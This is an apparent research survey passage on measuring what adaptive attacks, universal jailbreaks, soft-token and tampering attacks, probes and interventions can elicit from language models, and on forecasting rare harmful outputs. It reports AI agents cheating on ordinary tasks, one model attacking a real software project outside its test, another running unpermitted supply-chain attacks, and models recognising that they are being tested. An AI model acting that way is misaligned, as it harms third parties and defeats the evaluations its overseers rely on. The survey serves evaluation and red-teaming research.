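The hand-written attack succeeded a tenth as often as the fixed set. Du and colleagues suggest this may be because the fixed set's creators had already optimised it against another agent, so it contained the results of an earlier search. The hand-written attack also did badly against an agent with no defence, a warning sign of the kind Athalye and colleagues described. If the developers had tried only that attack, they could have reported a 0.6 per cent success rate under an "adaptive" test and missed attacks that worked about 20 times as often.

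Every successful attack from either of the stronger searches had changed the descriptions of the agent's tools, and RATION is designed for attackers who cannot change them. Du and colleagues therefore added a safeguard that restores the original descriptions, then reran both searches from scratch. The success rate fell to 1.2 per cent, with up to 200 runs allowed for each task. This leaves one of the smallest gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks in any of these studies, although the defence's developers ran the searches and an outside team might find another way past it.

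### How long do experts need?

The effort needed to break a safeguard is often more informative than a pass rate, because it shows how much searching the attack required. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, explains that this is a reusable method for getting accurate harmful help throughout a long project, and that finding one is much harder than provoking one bad reply.

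Davies reported that the time needed to get past the safeguards of some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Getting past safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Protection depended little on how capable a model was, and Davies credits the gains to engineering work on the safeguards. AISI had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

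AISI has continued to find universal jailbreaks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one in 2026 for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied for the test.

More recent comparisons measure an attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what it cost in July to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, and Grok cost only $24 in its weakest subject. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

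If a team breaks a model in seven hours, an equally well-placed attacker needs at most seven hours, and a better team might be faster. But if FAR.AI's attacks fail at a cost of $14,000, that figure isn't a minimum, because a different attack might still succeed for less. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as automation improves. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

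Gray Swan instead measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In its November 2026 results, this was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7 per cent on chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent on biological weapons. An attacker who can try many times has a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

### Misbehaviour that no attacker provokes

All these tests start from an attacker's goal. A model may also misbehave during ordinary work, without anyone trying to make it, and then the searcher has to guess which situations to check. Gray Swan uses a fixed set of 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Such a test can be used to compare models, but it can find cheating only in the situations its designers thought of.

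*Auditor models* make this search adaptive. Anthropic's Petri and the investigator agents from Transluce, a research organisation, both use one AI model to probe another. The auditor can set up a situation and choose its next step based on the target's response, so it can follow up an odd reply that a fixed test would count as a pass.

Two results for GPT-6 Astra show why the choice of test situations matters. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, AISI reported simulations in which Astra carried out *supply-chain attacks* (planting harmful code in software that other people rely on) without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results are compatible because a model can behave better on average but worse in one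 dangerous kind of situation.

AISI had found this behaviour by accident during a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that was not part of the test. AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often judged such an attack to be harmful, so a test that only asked for its judgement would have missed the problem.

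Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. OpenAI lists this problem among the limits of its own alignment tests. In September it revised Astra's system card to state that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves elsewhere.

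## When does a strong search put in what it then finds?

Anyone who can adjust a model's input or weights freely enough can make it output almost anything, including text that was never in its training data. In *answer-forcing*, the search supplies the answer and the model only repeats it, as when a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question. An optimised search can encode the answer in a form nobody can read, so even the person running it may not notice.

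### Three vectors for any answer

A language model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of a few thousand numbers. A *soft token* is a list of the same length that a searcher chooses, and it need not match any real token. In a soft token attack, the searcher adds a few soft tokens to a question and uses gradients to adjust their numbers until the model gives a particular answer. Researchers used such attacks to recover supposedly unlearned information and took success as evidence that the unlearning had failed.

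Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried the same attack on models that had no relevant knowledge to unlearn. They asked about fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark. Some models had been fine-tuned on these authors, some had been fine-tuned and then put through one of seven unlearning methods, and some had never been trained on them. Whenever 3,000 steps of optimisation failed, the researchers doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed.

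| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The measure could miss a small real difference, because the numbers go up by doubling and vary a lot between questions. But an auditor who attacked only the unlearned models would have concluded that all seven methods had failed, even though the same attack would also have "recovered" the authors from a model that had not been trained on them.

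Chen and colleagues also used soft tokens to make a model output random strings, which no model could have memorised. One soft token was enough to produce a string of 150 characters, which is longer than any text in TOFU, and ten were enough for more than 400. The characters came from a set of 94, so 150 of them contain about 980 bits. A soft token of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits.

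*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) takes this much further, with one trained vector that makes an unaltered model reproduce up to 1,568 tokens. The model can predict some of the words in ordinary prose itself, but nearly all of a random text has to come from the vector. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), suggests that the vector may work by brittle steering, such as capturing the model's attention, without giving the model information it can use flexibly.

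### Counting the bits in a prompt

Ordinary tokens carry much less information than soft ones. A prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary of V carries at most

n × log₂ V bits.

A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 312 bits. Naming the right answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so one suffix can hold the answers to 156 questions. If a searcher fits a new suffix to each question, each suffix has 156 times the capacity it needs to supply the answer, so even a perfect score proves nothing about the model.

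A single suffix for 1,000 questions would need 2,000 bits to encode all the answers, so it could not produce a perfect score by itself. But a middling score takes far fewer bits. An ideal code that spread 312 bits of hints over all the questions could raise accuracy from 25 to about 56 per cent. A real prompt would probably do much worse, because the model would have to decode the hints. Still, the bit count alone cannot rule out answer-forcing.

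Testing on held-out questions is a better safeguard. If the searcher fits the suffix to one set of questions and tests it on 1,000 others, the suffix cannot be a list of the test answers, because they had no influence on it. A large gain must then come from the model or from a pattern the two sets share.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examine an earlier attack that used a 100-token prefix to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology to nearly 55 per cent. They estimate that the prefix could carry about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers amounted to about 1,430, so they conclude that the prefix might have contained the answers. But the attackers had fitted it to fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The examples used to fit a prompt often set a much lower limit on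 the answers it contains than its capacity does.

Feng and colleagues also tried to show that a prompt can inject knowledge. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the questions, then fitted a prefix to this trained model using seven of them. Putting the prefix before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The prefix may have carried over memorised answers, but it may also have helped the original model use what it already knew or exploit patterns in the answer options. Fitting another prefix to the original model on the same seven questions would help to separate these explanations.

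The same kind of count can support a claim that a model has memorised something. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) count a text as memorised if it is longer than the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly. Adding two optimised tokens to a request for a famous quotation made a Llama 2 model produce one particular 16-word quotation. Two tokens carry about 30 bits, too few to spell out the quotation. For texts posted online after the model's training, the search did not find prompts shorter than the text. The test can wrongly count a text as memorised, since "count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a long output that needs no memorised text.

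### When fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning can put much more into a model than a prompt can, and testing on held-out questions does not always reveal this. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, so its original training could not have included anything about them, yet its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The benchmark evidently contains patterns that carry over from one question to another. An auditor who fine-tuned an unlearned model in the same way might have mistaken this improvement for recovered memory.

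Deeb and Roger avoided the problem by using facts that cannot be guessed from one another. That works for dates of unrelated events, but it cannot work for a skill such as addition, where every example follows the same rule.

For skills, the amount of training needed is more informative. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on five samples from outside the forget set raised an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, nearly the original 64.4. A model cannot learn a thousand biology answers from five samples, so it must have kept most of the knowledge behind its answers, even though the fine-tuning might have repaired a damaged ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

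Someone assessing a model's danger may not need to know whether training revealed a skill or taught it, since anyone with the same examples and access to the weights could produce the skill too. The difference matters more if the claim is that unlearning failed, or if users can reach the model only through prompts.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A search inside a model can also add the information it then finds. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the model may have computed the property, or the probe may have learned to compute it from its training examples.

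Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. Their real task was labelling words by part of speech, using a probe on ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this *control task*.

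| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with only 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the standard neural network could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure also affected conclusions about where ELMo stores grammar. Its first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but worse selectivity.

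Random labels are an imperfect control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts a language model scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, although other tests suggested that it learned little of the real task by itself. A control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states will recover a correct answer when copied from a model's written reasoning into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only their position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes did better with the real labels.

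### Interventions that open an unused path

Even a selective probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To test that, researchers copy part of the activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradients to learn which direction in the activations to copy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how copying along a learned direction can create a pathway that the model does not normally use.

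Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is the third plus twice the second. The third value carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero. Suppose the network is processing 1, and a researcher copies in activations from a run on 5, along a direction that mixes the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The intervention appears to have found where the network stores its input, but the third value, which normally carries it, is still 1.

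Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small when it had to choose the right name. They applied DAS to neurons that Wang and colleagues had not found important for the task. Copying activations along one learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while copying all the neurons' activations increased it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. At another location, where the earlier circuit analysis suggested the signal should be, a learned direction kept most of its effect after the same change.

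In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that this test also rejects the correct answer in the three-value network, where the direction for the third value keeps only 20 per cent of its effect after the same correction. They also note that the patch in GPT-2 small changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Whichever view is right, the 46.7 per cent does not measure what those neurons contribute in an ordinary run.

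One control that involves no learning is to copy the entire activation state at the same location. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when a state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. In one small model judging film reviews, a direction learned by DAS had about three times the effect of the whole state, so the rest of the state must have pushed the output back by about twice the whole state's effect.

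DAS usually trains the direction to make the wanted answer as likely as possible, which rewards larger and larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared. They also found that ordinary DAS produced effects at some locations where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

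Researchers sometimes look for an *alignment map* to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. The map translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If changing a variable through the map changes the network's output the way it would change the algorithm's, they take this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network can be matched to any algorithm for a task it solves if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. Their main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output. They then trained neural networks as maps for the name-choosing task, and these maps matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights.

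These scores came from sentences outside the maps' training data, but this did not expose the problem because a flexible map can learn the rule itself and apply it to new sentences. Simple linear maps did not have this problem. They came close to a perfect score only when the model had been trained. But allowing only linear maps assumes that models store information linearly, which may not always be true.

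Search can also build a working network by deleting parts of an untrained one. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave each weight in a random image classifier a score, used gradients to improve the scores, and kept the top 30 per cent of the weights without changing their values. The remaining network classified 73.3 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, matching the accuracy of a slightly larger network trained in the ordinary way.

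They explain that such subnetworks should exist because, if each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good and there are S of them, the chance that none is good is roughly (1 − q)ˢ, which approaches zero as S grows. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found subnetworks that could translate between languages. With a trained embedding layer, these scored 92 to 98 per cent as high as ordinary trained models.

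The search by Ramanujan and colleagues trained a classifier by choosing weights in a random network instead of adjusting them. They describe the resulting subnetwork as hidden in the random one, and in a sense it was there from the start, but choosing 30 per cent of about 69 million weights takes around 60 million bits of information, which the search took from labelled images. Choosing the 26 attention heads of GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit from the model's 144 takes fewer than 100 bits, which leaves little room for the search to build a skill. Selecting a circuit from many thousands of connections leaves more room, so the result needs to be compared with that of the same search on a randomised model.

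### The best of many noisy scores

Luck can also make a search appear to find an ability that the model lacks. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses the answers to 200 four-option questions. Its expected score is 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If a tester tries 100 useless prompts and reports the best score, that score will average about 33 per cent. Testing the winning prompt on fresh questions would remove this bias, and its expected score would fall back to 25 per cent.

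The size of the bias can help separate real gains from luck. If five useless attacks were tried on a test with 1,300 questions, roughly the size of the hazardous biology test, the best would score about 1.4 points above the true value on average. The best prompt attack by Che and colleagues on the model treated with representation rerouting gained 2 points, which might be luck, while their best tampering attack gained 40 points.

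*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to human emotions because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Some of the many comparisons between the model's activations and the sentiment of film reviews were statistically significant before correction. A standard correction removes such results, but it cannot remove a real effect that the probe or map has created. To check for such effects, the paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network.

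### Which controls rule out what

| Control | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A similar model that never had the knowledge | Answers and skills that come only from the search | Other differences between the two models |
| Held-out questions | A list of answers taken from the fitting examples | Shared patterns, and rules the search has learned |
| One attack for all prompts | A different answer hidden in each attack | Hints that help a little on many questions |
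| Independent facts | Working out one answer from another | Facts hidden separately, and all skills |
| Comparing search cost between models | Success that any model would show at that cost | Savings that come from related knowledge |
| Fresh questions for the winning attack | Luck in picking the highest score | Flaws that affect every version of the test |

The comparison model has to suit the claim. A random network has learned nothing, not even grammar, so beating it shows only that the real model learned something useful. For an unlearning claim, the best comparison is a model trained on the same data without the material in question. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), uses such a model to define what ideal unlearning would produce. This model is usually too expensive to train, but a model released before the material existed is a cheap substitute. Phi-1.5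 served as one for the fictitious authors.

Comparing how many tokens it takes to attack each model works only if the search is weak enough for those numbers to differ. Soft tokens are so powerful that about three were enough for every model. Attacks made of real tokens might separate the models better because they have less power to force an output. A stronger search is usually better, but not here, because a search that succeeds equally easily on every model cannot distinguish between them.

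### What "contains" can still mean

These results do not overturn the definition that a model contains a behaviour if some search can bring it out without supplying it. They do show that success alone cannot establish the second condition. A practical test is to run the same search, with the same budget, on the model M and on a similar model M₀ that never learned the behaviour, and to calculate

success rate on M − success rate on M₀.

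Schwarzschild and colleagues describe an earlier measure of memorisation that has the same form, comparing models trained with and without a given text. They consider it impractical for legal disputes because it requires retraining many models.

In the soft token attacks on TOFU, both models give the chosen answer, so the difference is zero and success is not evidence of stored knowledge. The effects of DAS and flexible alignment maps need a similar comparison before anyone attributes them to the model. The extraction of whole books from their opening words easily passes this test, since a model that had never seen a book could not continue it word for word. Deeb and Roger's results also pass, because they used independent facts and tested a model without the knowledge. Much of the recovery by Che and colleagues passes too, because the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted training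 on the same subject for much longer.

Some cases remain unclear even with a good comparison. A model trained on chemistry might learn a dangerous procedure from ten examples, while a model without chemistry would need ten thousand. Before that training, the first model may never have been able to carry out the procedure, yet it already had most of what the procedure requires. "Contains" has no sharp boundary here, so the number of examples needed is more useful to an evaluator than a yes or no. A behaviour that passes these tests may still be too rare to matter in use.

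## Can a small search predict what a larger one would find?

A developer may test a model on thousands of queries before release, and users may then send it billions. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often an unseen failure can occur, but it uses only the number of clean tests. Researchers can learn more from the same tests by measuring how close each one came to failure and extrapolating the trend. All such forecasts assume that unseen failures resemble the observed near misses.

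### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get refusals in testing, even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, researchers can calculate its elicitation probability in a single run by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to successive tokens. Otherwise they have to sample many answers.

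The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a small evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share: ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. The result, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, is the score to expect from the riskiest of n queries.

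The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three kinds of distribution, regardless of what the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail forms a straight line on this plot. They justify this by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls as training increases, so the assumption needs checking against data.

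The fit is easier to follow if p is written as 10⁻ᶻ. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies z by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the tenth-riskiest has one in a million. The tenth-riskiest of 1,000 is roughly as risky as the riskiest of 100 would be, so a tenfold increase has cut z from 6 to 4, or by a third. (The real method uses all ten values.)

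| Number of queries | z for the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The smaller risks also add up. On these numbers, a model that answered each of 100,000 queries once would have about a 10 per cent chance of giving at least one harmful answer. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 evaluation queries would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

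### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each subject. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the results for much larger sets, on two Claude models and their base versions. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

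| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Yet 72 per cent of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. The line underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time and the bell curve 72 per cent, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

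Those tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained a key word. For sets of up to 10,000 queries, the predictions were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Reusing the highest value from the evaluation as the prediction gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. However, a key word is a crude sign of useful instructions, and these probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling.

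The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. The researchers gave Claude 100,000 sets of instructions, for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the evaluation had raised that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The bell curve's forecasts were off by 0.18 in those cases, so the method's advantage was modest.

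Because the line depends on only ten values, a different sample of queries can change it noticeably. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but going from a thousand queries to a billion would be a millionfold. Pernice and Aranguri add in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the trend may reflect the variety of prompts in the dataset more than how the model's answers vary in a given situation.

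Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast without assuming a particular shape for the tail of the distribution. If a share F of the evaluation queries have a probability of harm below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula closely predicted the results for the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the new queries reworded requests the evaluation had already covered. Their result is therefore only weak evidence of how well the formula would work for requests on a new subject.

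### Ordinary users and attackers

Jones and colleagues object that optimised search errs in both directions. It can find cases that are too rare to come up in practice. For example, a gradient search might find forty strange tokens that make a model misbehave but that no ordinary user will ever type. It can also miss cases by searching the wrong space or getting stuck at a local optimum.

This is a good objection when the concern is accidents, but an attacker doesn't sample from ordinary use. Someone who finds those forty tokens can send them a thousand times or publish them, and their rarity in ordinary text offers no protection. Jones and colleagues concede that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They studied changes in the number of queries but not the kind, and even their misuse tests simulated a non-adaptive attacker by using the same instructions to generate all the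 queries on each subject. Their forecasts therefore apply to an attacker who keeps trying in the same way.

A forecast can also mislead if it is based on a search of the wrong space. Prompt attacks on the rerouted model recovered almost nothing, so a trend fitted to them would hardly have predicted how much tampering restored. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the forecast as real queries arrive after release. That would help with gradual changes in use, but a sudden new attack could succeed before it showed up in the trend.

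### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton searched a known distribution for inputs that make a very small model rank a chosen token first. They also tried to estimate the probability of drawing such an input without finding one. One method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder. It then combines every favouring part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and some may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

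The method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Input search tends to underestimate it, because for the rarest tokens it often finds no input that produces the token and so gives an estimate of zero. The original comparison handled these zeros with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

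Parulekar and Liu instead used *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one activation in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next. The estimated probability of passing six thresholds is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. At each step the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly, so it doesn't need a million samples.

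When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than the decomposition for models with one and four layers, and about as accurate for models with two. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the decomposition could do better because it erred toward overestimating. Both methods rely on activations from ordinary inputs. If an unusual input produces activations unlike any of those, neither method has a sound basis for estimating how likely that is.

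Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model gives harmful whole answers by extrapolating from a less safe version of it. They took a small Qwen model and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed, and mixed the two models' scores for each next token in different proportions. As the original model's share rose, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell roughly in a straight line. For example, if the rate is 1 in 10 when the original's share is 60 per cent, 1 in 100 at 70 per cent and 1 in 1,000 at 80 per cent, the line predicts 1 in 100,000 for the original alone.

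The test was to identify which of the harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. This shows that it can sort requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere. The extrapolation would also not help if something other than refusal was preventing the behaviour, because removing refusal would not make the behaviour common.

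### Trying the same request again and again

An attacker can also repeat the same harmful requests until the model gives in. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the share of requests that succeed within k attempts is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

The average success rate on the first attempt isn't enough to forecast this, as two invented sets of requests show.

| | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
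|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Half succeed 2% of the time, half never | 1% | 43% | 50% |

Researchers have often predicted the success rate for large numbers of attempts by measuring it for small numbers and extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this can fail. The points on the plot come from the same sample, so their errors are related, and some points are much more reliable than others. The success rate may also settle into a steady trend only after more attempts than the tester can run.

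They instead fit a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to describe how the success probabilities vary between requests. With parameters α and β, the predicted share of successful requests after k attempts is

1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally common, for instance, α and β are both 1 and the share still unsuccessful is 1/(k + 1). Kazdan and colleagues also gave more attempts to the requests that had succeeded least, because those determine what happens when k is large. Compared with results from 10,000 real attempts per request, their predictions were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods for every model and budget they tested.

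Measuring only first attempts can rank attacks incorrectly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which also predicts success over many attempts from a few, found that an attack that succeeds less often at first can overtake another because its success rate grows faster with more attempts.

Two other papers found results that these simple curves do not fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some harmful behaviours appeared nearly every time, while many appeared rarely or not at all in 100 attempts. A single beta distribution could not describe this split, even with a separate group added at a probability of zero. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success did not follow one fixed power law. With only 400 prompts, the end of the curve depended on the few hardest ones, so a larger set might have given a different forecast.

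A small search tells the tester least about the requests that rarely succeed. A request that has failed 100 times might succeed once in 1,000 attempts or never, so the tester can't be sure what would happen in 10,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and that each has the same probability of success, which is above zero. They explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, because this changes the probability.

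### Can tampering stand in for attacks nobody has invented?

Che and colleagues used attacks on the weights or activations of their unlearned models to estimate what future prompt attacks might achieve, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. They compared results across 65 models, most of them saved at successive stages of unlearning, and treated the five prompt attacks as examples of attacks an evaluator had not foreseen.

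The better of two methods for fine-tuning on biology papers raised accuracy at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed an attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

Milder kinds of tampering better predicted how much a prompt attack would recover. Success with prompts correlated with success from fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, from deleting the least important 15 per cent of weights, and from pushing the activations in a chosen direction. These correlations were weaker for AISI's private attack, and only the first two remained clear.

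To measure how much tampering attacks help prediction, Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks did not improve predictions of the average result under prompt attacks. The gain for the worst result was small partly because the prompt attacks were so similar, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between them. A new kind of attack might have less in common with the known ones, which could make tampering attacks more useful for prediction but would also make any forecast less certain.

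There were several exceptions. In a separate experiment on getting past refusals in nine models, success with tampering did not clearly correlate with success with the standard prompt attacks. Fine-tuning still did at least as well as those attacks on eight of the nine models, and someone had already trained the ninth not to refuse. But fine-tuning did not usually beat a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. On a different biology test from AISI, most kinds of tampering predicted little beyond what the original test scores already had.

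The Hindi filler text that Jang and colleagues used provides an informal check. It did much better against ELM than the five prompt attacks had, but it still recovered less than tampering did, though that comparison is loose because it involves two different ELM models.

Tampering has a good record on these models as a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks can elicit. But the models all derive from one Llama 3 model, and many are successive versions from the same training run, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. The estimate can also be much too high, as it was for the rerouted model. It is cautious only if fine-tuning can bring out every ability that a prompt could. A long conversation might draw on abilities that a few steps of training on biology papers don't bring out.

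### Counting the bugs that nobody has found

Software testers have a similar problem. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and when it stops finding bugs, the tester needs to know how much risk remains. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme compares this to estimating how many species an ecological survey has missed. In a program, a species might be a path through the code.

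A standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the species that have turned up only once:

chance that the next input reveals a new species ≈ f₁ / n,

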